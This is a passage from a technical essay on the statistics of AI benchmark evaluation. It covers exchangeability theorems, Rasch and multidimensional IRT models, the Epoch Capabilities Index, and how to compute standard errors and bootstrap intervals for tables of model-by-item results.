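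The 2PL model also fits the example where the AI models swap ranks, but only if image items have a negative slope, so that more "ability" makes success less likely. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) require slopes to be zero or positive. With this restriction, the model needs a second ability to fit the example.

### Conditions that involve only the results

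Monotonicity is a claim about a hidden θ, so nobody can check it directly. Ellis and Junker (1997), in *A characterization of monotone unidimensional latent variable models*, consider a fixed, infinite sequence of items and a test-taker drawn at random. They prove that the results have a useful one-dimensional, monotone model if and only if they satisfy vanishing conditional dependence and conditional association, two conditions that involve only observable results. "Useful" is a term from Junker's *Conditional Association, Essential Independence and Monotone Unidimensional Item Response Models*, and it means that the trait varies between test-takers, that the expected share of correct answers rises with it, and that one can estimate it with any desired accuracy from enough responses.

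Vanishing conditional dependence means that a model's results on any two separate groups of items approach independence as we condition on its results on more and more other items. Separate exchangeability already implies this for almost every draw of φ and the items, by the previous section's argument about reserve items.

Separate exchangeability does not imply conditional association. Conditional association requires that any two scores computed from the same set of items have non-negative covariance across models, provided that neither score ever falls when a wrong answer becomes right. The same must hold within any group of models selected by their results on other items.

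The example with types A and B violates this condition. Across models, the covariance between a programming item and an image item is

½ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) − 0.65 × 0.5 = −0.015.

Conditioning on other results is essential. Suppose we add a third type of model, equally common, that solves every item with probability 0.1. The covariance between the two items is now +0.039, because the weak type usually fails both. If we keep only the models that solved at least 30% of a long list of other items, half of them about programming, we remove nearly all the weak models and the covariance returns to about −0.015. So all pairs of benchmarks can be positively correlated even when models are specialised, as long as some models are much weaker than others at everything.

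Even when both conditions hold, Ellis and Junker show only that the trait is unique in an ordinal sense. Stretching the θ scale in some places, compressing it in others and adjusting the response curves to match leaves the distribution of results unchanged. The scale can therefore be used to rank models, but not to measure how far apart they are.

### Lauritzen's theorem

The Rasch model has a property that singles it out. Write λ_i for e^θ_i and η_j for e^(−d_j), so that the odds that model i solves item j are λ_i η_j. Let r_i be the number of items that model i solves and c_j the number of models that solve item j. Given the abilities and difficulties, the probability of a table x is

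P(x) = ∏_ij (λ_i η_j)^(x_ij) / (1 + λ_i η_j) = (∏_i λ_i^(r_i)) (∏_j η_j^(c_j)) / ∏_ij (1 + λ_i η_j).

The probability depends only on the row and column totals. Georg Rasch, who introduced the model in 1960, also tried to derive it from this property. Lauritzen writes that Rasch's 1971 proof is inaccurate but repairable. Such derivations usually assumed that the cells were independent, but Lauritzen assumes exchangeability instead.

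His theorem is about infinite arrays of zeros and ones that satisfy two conditions:

- the array is separately exchangeable;
- the probability of any m × n corner of the array depends only on the row and column totals of that corner.

Every such array is a mixture of dissociated arrays whose response functions satisfy the following equation for any two models u and u* and any two items v and v*:

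φ(u, v) [1 − φ(u, v*)] [1 − φ(u*, v)] φ(u*, v*) = [1 − φ(u, v)] φ(u, v*) φ(u*, v) [1 − φ(u*, v*)].

In the regular case, where every probability is strictly between 0 and 1, the solutions are exactly the Rasch models. Abilities are independent draws from one distribution, difficulties are independent draws from another, and the analyst may be uncertain about both distributions. Lauritzen calls this a random Rasch model.

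The proof relies on a small operation called a switch. Suppose model 1 solves item 1 but not item 2, while model 2 solves item 2 but not item 1. A switch exchanges these results, so that model 1 solves only item 2 and model 2 only item 1:

| | Before: item 1 | Before: item 2 | After: item 1 | After: item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A switch leaves the totals of both models and both items unchanged. Herbert Ryser proved in 1957 that a series of switches can turn any table of zeros and ones into any other with the same row and column totals. The condition on totals therefore holds exactly when no switch changes a table's probability.

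Lauritzen next shows that this remains true after conditioning on the row and column variables. Roughly, this is because a switch changes only four cells, and the rest of the infinite table already determines everything that matters about these variables. Once we fix the variables, the four cells are independent, so the probabilities of the "before" and "after" blocks are the two sides of the equation above.

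The Rasch form follows by algebra. Write ρ for the odds φ/(1 − φ). Dividing both sides of the equation by the four failure probabilities gives ρ(u, v) ρ(u*, v*) = ρ(u, v*) ρ(u*, v), and hence

ρ(u, v) = ρ(u, v*) ρ(u*, v) / ρ(u*, v*).

If we fix a reference model u* and a reference item v*, ρ(u, v*) depends only on the model and ρ(u*, v) only on the item. The logarithm of the product is then an ability minus a difficulty.

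The condition on totals is much stronger than exchangeability. In the example where models change places, the probability that a type A model solves a programming item and fails an image item while a type B model does the reverse is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.144. If the two models switch results, every total stays the same, but the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.016, one ninth as large. Anyone who expects a programming model's successes to cluster on programming items has to reject the condition.

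The equation also has solutions in which some probabilities are 0 or 1. For example, a model might always solve items whose difficulty is no greater than its ability, and always fail the rest. Neither block in the switch can then occur, so both sides of the equation are zero. Lauritzen also describes hybrids, in which the outcome is random only when a model of medium ability attempts an item of medium difficulty. He finds these hybrids unusual but "by no means counterintuitive". Some benchmark items are so easy that every recent model solves them, so the regular case is an idealisation.

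### Two tables with the same totals

Lauritzen compares two tables, x and y, to show that exchangeability does not imply the condition on totals. Each string of digits below gives one model's results on items 1, 2 and 3.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Model 3 | 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

Tables x and y both have row totals of 1, 1 and 2 and column totals of 1, 1 and 2. A single switch in rows 2 and 3 and columns 1 and 3 turns x into y. Reordering rows and columns cannot do this, because y has two identical rows and x has none. Separate exchangeability therefore allows the two tables to have different probabilities.

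Take the response function φ(u, v) = uv, where higher values of u mean stronger models and higher values of v mean easier items. To find the probability of y, we first average over the row variables. Models 1 and 2 each solve only item 3, and each contributes

∫ u v_3 (1 − u v_1)(1 − u v_2) du = v_3 [1/2 − (v_1 + v_2)/3 + v_1 v_2/4].

Model 3 solves items 1 and 2 and contributes v_1 v_2 (1/3 − v_3/4). The product of the three contributions splits into a part with v_3 and a part with v_1 and v_2:

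- ∫ v_3² (1/3 − v_3/4) dv_3 = 7/144;
- ∫∫ v_1 v_2 [1/2 − (v_1 + v_2)/3 + v_1 v_2/4]² dv_1 dv_2 = 161/20736.

Hence P(y) = (7 × 161)/(144 × 20736) = 1127/2985984.

In x, model 1 makes the same contribution as before. Model 2 solves only item 1 and contributes v_1 [1/2 − (v_2 + v_3)/3 + v_2 v_3/4], and model 3 contributes v_2 v_3 (1/3 − v_1/4). Integrating over v_1 gives (44 − 27v_2)/1728, and integrating over v_3 gives (12 − 7v_2)/144. What remains is

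P(x) = ∫ v_2 (44 − 27v_2)(12 − 7v_2) dv_2 / (1728 × 144) = 1207/2985984.

So x is about 7% more probable than y, although every total is the same. For φ(u, v) = uv, Lauritzen instead prints 665/2985984 for x and 1/4096 for y, which are the correct values for φ(u, v) = 1 − uv. With that second function, y is about 10% more probable than x. His conclusion holds for both functions.

Only y and four reorderings of x have these row and column totals. In a Rasch model all five tables are equally likely, so y has probability 20% given the totals. That probability is 18.9% under uv and 21.5% under 1 − uv, so the arrangement of the successes provides evidence about φ beyond the totals. One small table provides very little evidence, but a matrix with hundreds of rows and columns contains a very large number of blocks this size.

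The same goes for the score of a single model. A statistic is sufficient for an unknown quantity if the rest of the data contain no further information about that quantity. In a Rasch model with known item difficulties, the number of items solved is sufficient for ability. This isn't true under φ = uv. Suppose two items have known v values of 0.9 and 0.3, and a model solves exactly one of them. If its u is 0.9, it is 11.5 times as likely to have solved the easier one as the harder one. If its u is 0.3, the ratio is only 3.7. Solving only the easier item is therefore better evidence of high ability than solving only the harder one, though both give a score of 1 out of 2. In the 2PL model with known slopes, the sufficient score is the sum of the slopes of the solved items. Ranking models by plain accuracy on a shared set of items uses all the information about ability if the Rasch model is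 right, but may discard some otherwise.

### Goldstein's argument from finite tables

In comments published with Lauritzen's paper, Michael Goldstein, a statistician at Durham, discusses the theorem using an imaginary television show in which every man kisses every woman once and a judge rates each kiss good or bad. A statistician would routinely fit an additive model for the log-odds, with one number for each contestant. Goldstein asks why anyone should believe in such numbers. By the theorem, anyone who judges the rows and the columns exchangeable, and holds that only the totals matter, must assign the same probabilities to the observable outcomes as someone who believes that each contestant has a true value.

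The proof is about infinite tables, and Goldstein worries that it might depend on a step with no finite counterpart, so he sketches a finite argument to show that it does not. He supposes there are three levels of ability among the men and three among the women. In a large table, the row and column totals are enough to sort people into these levels, and exchangeability then gives each of the nine combinations its own success rate. If the best women are the standard, their results with the three groups of men fix the men's values, and the best men's results with the other two groups of women fix those women's values. This uses five of the nine rates. The switch condition determines the other four, which agree with the Rasch formula.

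In his reply, Lauritzen welcomes the argument but points out that a full finite version would need error bounds. These are hard to obtain because counting the tables of zeros and ones with given totals is extremely difficult.

By Goldstein's argument, an evaluator who reports a Rasch ability for an AI model assumes more than the exchangeability of models and items. The evaluator also assumes that once the totals are known, it doesn't matter which models solved which items. Evaluators can check this assumption against the results with the tests of Rasch fit that psychometricians have developed.

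### How many dimensions do benchmark results have?

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) is the largest item-level study so far. Its dataset, WILD, contains results for all 65 models on all 109,564 items from 163 tasks. A single factor explains almost 70% of the variance. Up to three factors are larger than expected in random data of the same size.

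They also tested how well different IRT models predict results. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted the item parameters on 55 models, then used each method to predict the other ten models' accuracy on unseen items from a few of their results. When all the items came from one task, the average errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Items seen | Rasch form | 2PL | Multidimensional |
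|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.76 | 8.93 | 8.53 |
| 16 | 6.91 | 5.39 | 5.46 |
| 128 | 3.52 | 3.41 | 3.38 |

Each method used the item-selection procedure that suited it best, so the differences do not come from the response functions alone. But within one task, extra dimensions make hardly any difference.

They matter more for predicting the new model's accuracy on tasks for which the method has none of that model's results. Krumdick and colleagues made such predictions for 112 tasks from results on 16 others. With 16 items, the 2PL and multidimensional models did about equally well overall, though the multidimensional model was much better on competition mathematics and the 2PL was better on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. With 128 items, the multidimensional model had the lower error on every task. A single ability is therefore a good summary when there are few results, but its shortcomings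 become clearer with more results.

These findings do not establish that language models have three abilities, since a multidimensional model can predict better just because the 2PL curve has the wrong shape. The share of the first factor also depends on which models are in the table. The models in WILD range from half a billion parameters to large commercial systems, and this spread produces a strong common factor, as the weak third type did in the earlier example. The main analysis leaves out models built for explicit reasoning, and most of the tasks are short.

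*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, illustrates how the dimensions depend on the items. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional model to the results of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six measure reasoning and ten measure safety, but the method did not use these labels. Ai2 found two main dimensions, which it calls general reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared each time it repeated the analysis.

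MMLU-Pro scores correlate with the reasoning dimension at 0.97. Scores on six benchmarks of jailbreaks and harmful requests correlate with the safety dimension at between −0.91 and −0.84, where the negative sign depends only on the arbitrary choice of axis direction.

Some benchmarks do not measure what their labels suggest. BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, correlates at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. WMDP, which covers dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, correlates at −0.89 with reasoning because its scoring rewards models for lacking that knowledge. An analyst who put WMDP and MMLU-Pro in one table would find a clear failure of monotonicity, which would disappear if the analyst scored right answers on WMDP as successes. Monotonicity therefore depends on how the items are scored as well as on their content.

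BenchMIRT was right 79% of the time when predicting whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, against 70% for a method that used only the model's average on the benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models by their accuracy on randomly chosen unseen questions. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 warns that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. For example, a set of 16 reasoning benchmarks might not produce a safety dimension.

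### What the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes

The best-known single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. By June 2026 it combined scores from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into probabilities. C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope (unrelated to the theorem's α). This is the 2PL form with whole benchmarks in place of items, so a cell holds an average score. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the table.

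One can fit this formula without assuming exchangeability, by treating every capability and difficulty as a fixed unknown. But using the fit to predict how the next model will do on a benchmark, or how existing models will do on the next benchmark, requires exchangeability or a similar assumption.

The formula assumes that capability has one dimension. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case" and that they chose it for simplicity. The predictions still work fairly well, explaining 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the errors form patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Here the models' ranking changes between two kinds of item, as in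 the small example above, though Ho and colleagues call the evidence weak. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses "Claudiness" to mean what remains after removing the main dimension.

Epoch AI justifies the single scale by the strong correlations between benchmarks. Its *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. But Epoch AI acknowledges in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. A stricter check would look at correlations among models of similar overall strength, as conditional association requires.

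One dimension fails more clearly when the table includes people. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) added nine groups of human test-takers. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI's and close to chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. No single index can reproduce both orderings. A model with four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than one with a single ability. But only 6% of the table was filled in, and repeated fits disagreed about what the four abilities were until the Lab also assumed that more expert groups of people are at least as good on every ability and that newer releases in a model family tend to be better. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. Sparse data can therefore show that one dimension is too few without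 determining what the others are.

The spacing of the index depends on its functional form. Shifting all the capabilities and difficulties by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, as does rescaling them and adjusting the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes the shift and scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It describes the resulting scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) objects that the modelling assumptions determine the intervals.

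The mathematics supports Lewis. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the two steps are nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.56. We could report e^C instead of C and rewrite the formula to match, as Lauritzen does when he writes the Rasch model with products. Every predicted score would stay the same, but the models would be at 5.0, 8.1 and 14.2, and the second step would be almost twice the first. Both scales put the models in the same order, and we cannot use the benchmark scores to choose between them.

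## What can one finite table establish, and with what margin of error?

An analyst who applies the Aldous-Hoover theorem to the SWE-bench Verified matrix assumes that its 134 rows and 500 columns are one corner of an infinite table. The theorem does not provide error bars, and to calculate them the analyst has to decide which other items, and sometimes which other models, the results are meant to represent.

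### Finite tables that do not extend

A table with m rows and n columns is finitely exchangeable if reordering its rows, its columns, or both independently leaves its distribution unchanged. It is extendible to r rows and q columns if it has the same distribution as the m × n corner of some separately exchangeable r × q table. The theorem requires the table to be extendible to every size.

Some tables do not extend at all. Suppose two models attempt two items, each model solves exactly one, and they never solve the same one. This leaves two possible tables, which we take to be equally likely:

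| | Table A: item 1 | Table A: item 2 | Table B: item 1 | Table B: item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one example, two models each answer two items, and the table of results is equally likely to be one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) or one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Swapping the rows turns one table into the other, and so does swapping the columns, so the distribution is exchangeable. But it cannot be extended to even a third item and remain exchangeable. Exchangeability would require a model's results on any two of the three items to differ, and three results that are each 0 or 1 cannot all differ. Volfovsky and Airoldi (2014), in *Sharp Total Variation Bounds for Finitely Exchangeable Arrays*, remark that people already knew the Aldous-Hoover representation can fail for finite tables, though apparently nobody had written it down.

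Quotas produce a milder and more realistic failure. In the running example, a strong model solves easy items with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.5, while a weak model solves them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1. Suppose a benchmark developer writes exactly 50 easy and 50 hard items and shuffles them. The items are exchangeable, but they resemble draws without replacement, because if item 1 is easy, only 49 of the other 99 are.

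Such draws are negatively correlated. Lin and colleagues give the covariance of two draws as −σ²/(N − 1), where N is the number of balls in the urn and σ² is their variance. Here the variance between items is 0.0625, so model 1's result on item 1 and model 2's result on item 2 have a covariance of −0.0625/99, or about −0.0006. In an infinite separately exchangeable table, the covariance of two cells in different rows and columns equals the variance due to α, the variable shared by the whole table, so it cannot be negative. The benchmark with quotas therefore cannot be a corner of any such table.

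A trade-off between abilities, in which strength in one area goes with weakness in another, can be consistent with infinite exchangeability, although Lin and colleagues count it as another violation. In the previous section's example, one type of model is better at programming items and the other at image items, and the covariance between a programming item and an image item is −0.015. But if half the items are of each kind and we don't know which are which, two results in the same row have a covariance of +0.0006, and the table can be extended indefinitely. The theorem rules out a negative covariance only for items whose labels carry no information.

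### How large the larger table has to be

A table may be part of a larger exchangeable table without being part of an infinite one. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) bounds the error this can cause for sequences. If we look at k results from an exchangeable sequence of n, and each result is 0 or 1, some mixture of independent draws matches the probability of every event involving those k results to within 2k/n. For ten results from a sequence of 1,000, the probabilities are therefore within two percentage points of those for part of an infinite exchangeable sequence. For results that can take any value, such as running times, the bound is k(k − 1)/(2n).

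Volfovsky and Airoldi prove a similar bound for tables. If an m × n table extends to r × q, the probability of any event differs from its probability under some infinitely exchangeable table by at most

β = 1 − [r(r − 1)...(r − m + 1)/r^m] × [q(q − 1)...(q − n + 1)/q^n].

This is the answer to a birthday problem. Pick m rows and n columns at random from the r × q table and copy the block where they meet. If we never pick the same row or column twice, the block has the same distribution as the original m × n table, by exchangeability. If we allow repeats, we could go on picking forever, so the block is a corner of an infinite exchangeable table. The two procedures give different blocks only if some row or column comes up twice, and β is the probability of that. When β is small, it is roughly m(m − 1)/2r + n(n − 1)/2q. (The paper's own statement of the rate has r and q the wrong way round.)

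If the SWE-bench Verified matrix is finitely exchangeable, a small block of three agents and four tasks within it behaves like part of an infinite table to within 3.4 percentage points. But to get β down to 1% for the whole matrix, the matrix would have to be a corner of an exchangeable table with about 1.8 million agents and 25 million tasks.

Evaluators rarely need that much, because β covers every possible event and most reports give only averages. For an average, the important quantity is the fraction of the population sampled. If the 500 tasks were a random sample from 10,000 candidates, the correct standard error of an agent's average over the candidates would be √(1 − 500/10,000) = 0.975 times the usual one, even though β would be nearly 1.

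Finite exchangeability alone gives almost no basis for prediction. Volfovsky and Airoldi show that every finitely exchangeable distribution is a mixture of distributions that are each uniform over the reorderings of a single table. The finitely exchangeable distribution that best fits one observed table covers only that table's reorderings, so it gives every other table probability zero and implies nothing about a 135th agent. Predictions about new agents or tasks depend on the further assumption that the observed table is part of a larger exchangeable one.

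### Accuracy on these items and on others like them

A model's fixed-benchmark accuracy is its expected accuracy on the specific items in the test, while its generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy on the population of items the test represents. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and show that they need different error bars.

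In the theorem's terms, generalized accuracy is the average of the response function φ(U_i, v) over all values of v. If the cell variable W_ij represents only random variation between runs, fixed-benchmark accuracy is the average of φ(U_i, V_j) over the items in the test.

Suppose the strong model attempts 100 items, drawn independently and equally likely to be easy or hard. Its generalized accuracy is 70%. Each result is 1 with probability 0.7, so its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the standard error of the average is √(0.21/100), or 4.6 percentage points. This ordinary binomial formula is correct here even though the items differ in difficulty, because the variance of a result that is 0 or 1 depends only on its mean, and the results of one known model on independently drawn items are independent.

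The variance of 0.21 has two parts. The model's probability of success is 0.2 above or below its average depending on the item, which contributes 0.04. Chance within an item contributes the other 0.17, the average of 0.09 for easy items and 0.25 for hard ones. Only this second part contributes to the standard error of fixed-benchmark accuracy, which is √(0.17/100), or 4.1 points, if 50 of the items are easy and 50 hard.

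Running the model several times on each item reduces only the chance within items, so it helps much more with fixed-benchmark accuracy.

| Runs per item | Standard error, fixed-benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| No limit | 0 | 2.0 points |

Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares several kinds of 95% interval on GPQA-Diamond. Evaluators often compute a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the population of similar questions, but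 are much too wide for fixed-benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on these particular questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in fixed-benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Generalized linear mixed models gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. These models add up several influences on the log-odds of success and treat some of them, such as question difficulty, as random draws. IRT models are closely related. The extra precision comes from stronger assumptions about the form of φ, and NIST says it depends on the model being "well specified".

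The same method separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on any one question but varied more from question to question. With one run per question, the binomial formula gives both tasks the same standard error. Repeated runs would improve the estimate of generalized accuracy more for the logic task, where more of the variation comes from inconsistency on single questions.

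Repeated runs may improve precision less in practice than in the running example, where differences between items account for 19% of the variance of the strong model's results. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found shares between 59% and 95% on a programming benchmark, depending on the model. Even an unlimited number of runs would reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy by only 23% at a share of 59%, and by less than 3% at 95%.

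These standard errors give a reliable confidence interval only if the average roughly follows a bell curve. According to work by Bowyer and colleagues that *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites, such intervals are unreliable with a few hundred items or fewer. For example, a model that solves 98 of 100 items gets an interval of 98% plus or minus 2.7 points, which extends above 100%.

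### The gap between two models

The weak model's generalized accuracy is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.24/100), or 4.9 points. If the two models had attempted separate sets of 100 items, the variances would add, and their 30-point gap would have a standard error of √((0.21 + 0.24)/100), or 6.7 points.

On an ordinary benchmark, both models attempt the same items. A test with more easy items than usual raises both scores, and part of that increase cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The strong model's probability of success varies by 0.2 either side of its average and the weak model's by 0.3, in the same direction, so their results on the same item have a covariance of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The variance of the difference on one item is therefore 0.21 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.06 = 0.33, and the standard error of the gap is 5.7 points.

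Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that evaluators report paired differences whenever they can. The reduction depends on the same items being hard for both models, which is not the case for types A and B in the example with programming and image items. With 100 items, the standard error of the gap between them is 7.0 points if we ignore the fact that they answered the same items and 7.1 if we account for it. The paired figure is still the right one. It is slightly larger because an unusual mix of items pushes the two scores in opposite directions.

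### The average of a whole table

Suppose we want the average accuracy of a population of models on a population of items, and m models each attempt n items. Let σ_M² be the covariance of two results in the same row, σ_I² the covariance of two results in the same column, and σ_E² the remaining variance of a single result, which consists of the interaction and the cell noise. In the running example, with strong and weak models equally common, these are 0.0225, 0.0625 and 0.1625.

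The variance of the table's average is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of cells, divided by (mn)². Each of the mn cells has

- covariance σ_M² + σ_I² + σ_E² with itself,
- covariance σ_M² with the n − 1 other cells in its row,
- covariance σ_I² with the m − 1 other cells in its column,
- covariance 0 with all the rest, if the array is dissociated.

Adding these up gives

Var(average) = [σ_M² + σ_I² + σ_E² + (n − 1)σ_M² + (m − 1)σ_I²]/(mn) = σ_M²/m + σ_I²/n + σ_E²/(mn).

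With 20 models and 100 items, the variance is 0.001125 + 0.000625 + 0.000081, which gives a standard error of 4.3 points. An analyst who treats the 2,000 cells as independent would report a standard error of √(0.2475/2000), or 1.1 points. Increasing the number of items to 10,000 only lowers the standard error from 4.3 to 3.4 points, because there are still just 20 models.

The distinction between fixed-benchmark and generalized accuracy applies to models as well as items. Suppose the table happens to contain ten models and 50 items of each kind.

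| What the average is meant to describe | Standard error |
|---|---|
| These 20 models on these 100 items | 0.9 points |
| These 20 models on the population of items | 2.7 points |
| The population of models on these 100 items | 3.5 points |
| The population of models on the population of items | 4.3 points |

None of these figures includes the uncertainty due to α. In the earlier example of a grading program that may be faulty, α alone gives the average a standard deviation of 13.8 points, and a larger table does not reduce it.

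### Resampling the rows and columns

Statistics more complicated than an average may have no convenient formula for the standard error. Statisticians then often use the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by drawing at random from the observed one, with replacement, and measures how much the statistic varies between them. *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000) examines how well this works for separately exchangeable tables.

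Drawing individual cells does not work, because it breaks up the rows and columns and therefore treats the cells as independent. In the running example, it would give about 1.1 points instead of 4.3. The alternative is to draw m rows with repetition, independently draw n columns with repetition, and copy the entries where they meet. For a large table, the variance of the average across such copies is close to

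σ_M²/m + σ_I²/n + 3σ_E²/(mn).

The bootstrap counts σ_E² three times, and only one of these counts is correct. The other two arise because chance makes the row and column averages differ even if all models are equally good and all items equally hard. The bootstrap treats this spread as real differences between models and between items. The error is small with 20 models and 100 items, where the bootstrap gives about 4.4 points instead of 4.3. But if models and items did not differ, the variance would be three times too large and the error bar 1.7 times too wide.

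McCullagh proves that no resampling scheme fully solves the problem. An unbiased estimate of the variance does exist. Let MS_M be n times the variance of the row averages, MS_I be m times the variance of the column averages, and MS_E be the mean square of what remains after subtracting row and column effects. Their expected values are nσ_M² + σ_E², mσ_I² + σ_E² and σ_E², so

(MS_M + MS_I − MS_E)/(mn)

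has the right expected value. It is the only quadratic function of the results that does so and ignores the order of the rows and columns. But it can be negative. If model 1 solves only item 1 and model 2 solves only item 2, all the row and column averages are equal, so MS_M and MS_I are 0 while MS_E is 1, and the estimate is −0.25.

A bootstrap variance is also a quadratic function of the results, and it can never be negative. McCullagh shows that every quadratic estimate that converges to the true variance is negative for some tables, so no bootstrap variance converges to the true variance. The proof covers all schemes that choose rows, columns or cells independently of the results. For an average, he proposes using the formula directly and setting MS_M − MS_E or MS_I − MS_E to zero when it is negative.

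The approximate method remains popular because it is simple and tends to overestimate uncertainty rather than underestimate it. Owen (2007) named it in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* and extended the analysis to tables with missing entries. His example is 100,480,507 Netflix ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers. On average, a rating is one of about 56,200 ratings of the same film. Resampling individual ratings therefore understates the part of the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,200.

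In a set of 100 million film ratings, the average was 3.616 on Sundays and 3.596 on Tuesdays. Even with that many ratings, it was not obvious that such a small difference was real. Owen resampled customers and films ten times and found that the average difference was about eight times its standard deviation, far too large to be due to chance.

Owen's variance formula treats the pattern of gaps as given and assumes that all rows have the same expected effect. The equal-effects assumption is doubtful for LiveCodeBench, where the gaps are among older and generally weaker models. The average of the filled cells is then biased, and resampling does not reveal the bias. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extend the approach to tables with more than two dimensions, which would suit an evaluation that also varies the scaffold. *Asymptotic results under multiway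 clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid in large tables for many statistics besides averages.

The average may not follow a bell curve when neither the rows nor the columns differ on average (Menzel, 2017), as in the earlier example where half the models specialise in law and half in mathematics. The average rises if the sample happens to contain too many law models and too many law items, and falls if it contains too many law models but too few law items. The deviation depends on the product of these two imbalances, and a product of two bell-shaped variables is not bell-shaped. This distortion persists however large the table becomes. Menzel proposes a different bootstrap that still converges to the right distribution in such cases.

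### Six models on MMLU

Lin and colleagues calculated how much it matters on MMLU whether the items are treated as fixed or as drawn from a wider population. They ran six small open-weight models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen3 families on all 14,042 questions, which cover 57 subjects, and scored each model by its average accuracy across subjects.

Questions from one subject share whatever makes that subject easy or hard for a model, so Lin and colleagues did not treat all the questions as exchangeable. They gave each subject its own probability of success and treated the questions within it as independent given that probability. They treated subjects as exchangeable within each of four broad domains, which include STEM and the humanities. They described how the probabilities vary within a domain with a beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1.

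Accuracy varies widely between subjects, from 39% to 95% for Gemma 2 9B. To check whether these differences were just noise, Lin and colleagues repeatedly split each subject's questions into random halves. Within each domain, they correlated the subjects' accuracies on the two halves. The average correlations were between 0.66 and 0.95, depending on the model and domain.

The table below compares 95% half-widths, in percentage points. Its last column rescales the exchangeable half-widths for reasons explained below.

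| Model | Score | Independent questions | Exchangeable subjects | Exchangeable, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 0.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 0.8 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 0.8 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 0.8 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

The exchangeable half-widths are four to seven times the independent ones, but part of that gap comes from how the two are calculated. The independent half-widths are a standard error times 1.96, the usual factor for a normal distribution. Lin and colleagues instead use a concentration inequality, a bound that holds for every distribution in a broad class, with a factor of √(2 ln 40), or 2.72. The last column replaces 2.72 with 1.96. Their method also uses upper limits on the variances instead of the actual variances, which adds roughly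 another 15% for Qwen3 8B and less for models with scores nearer 50%.

Most of the difference remains after these corrections. As a rough check, the 57 subject accuracies of Gemma 2 9B have a standard deviation of 15.5 points, so treating the subjects as independent draws gives a 95% half-width of 1.96 × 15.5/√57, or 4.0 points. The intervals also leave out some uncertainty, because Lin and colleagues treat the four domains as fixed and ignore the error in fitting the beta distributions.

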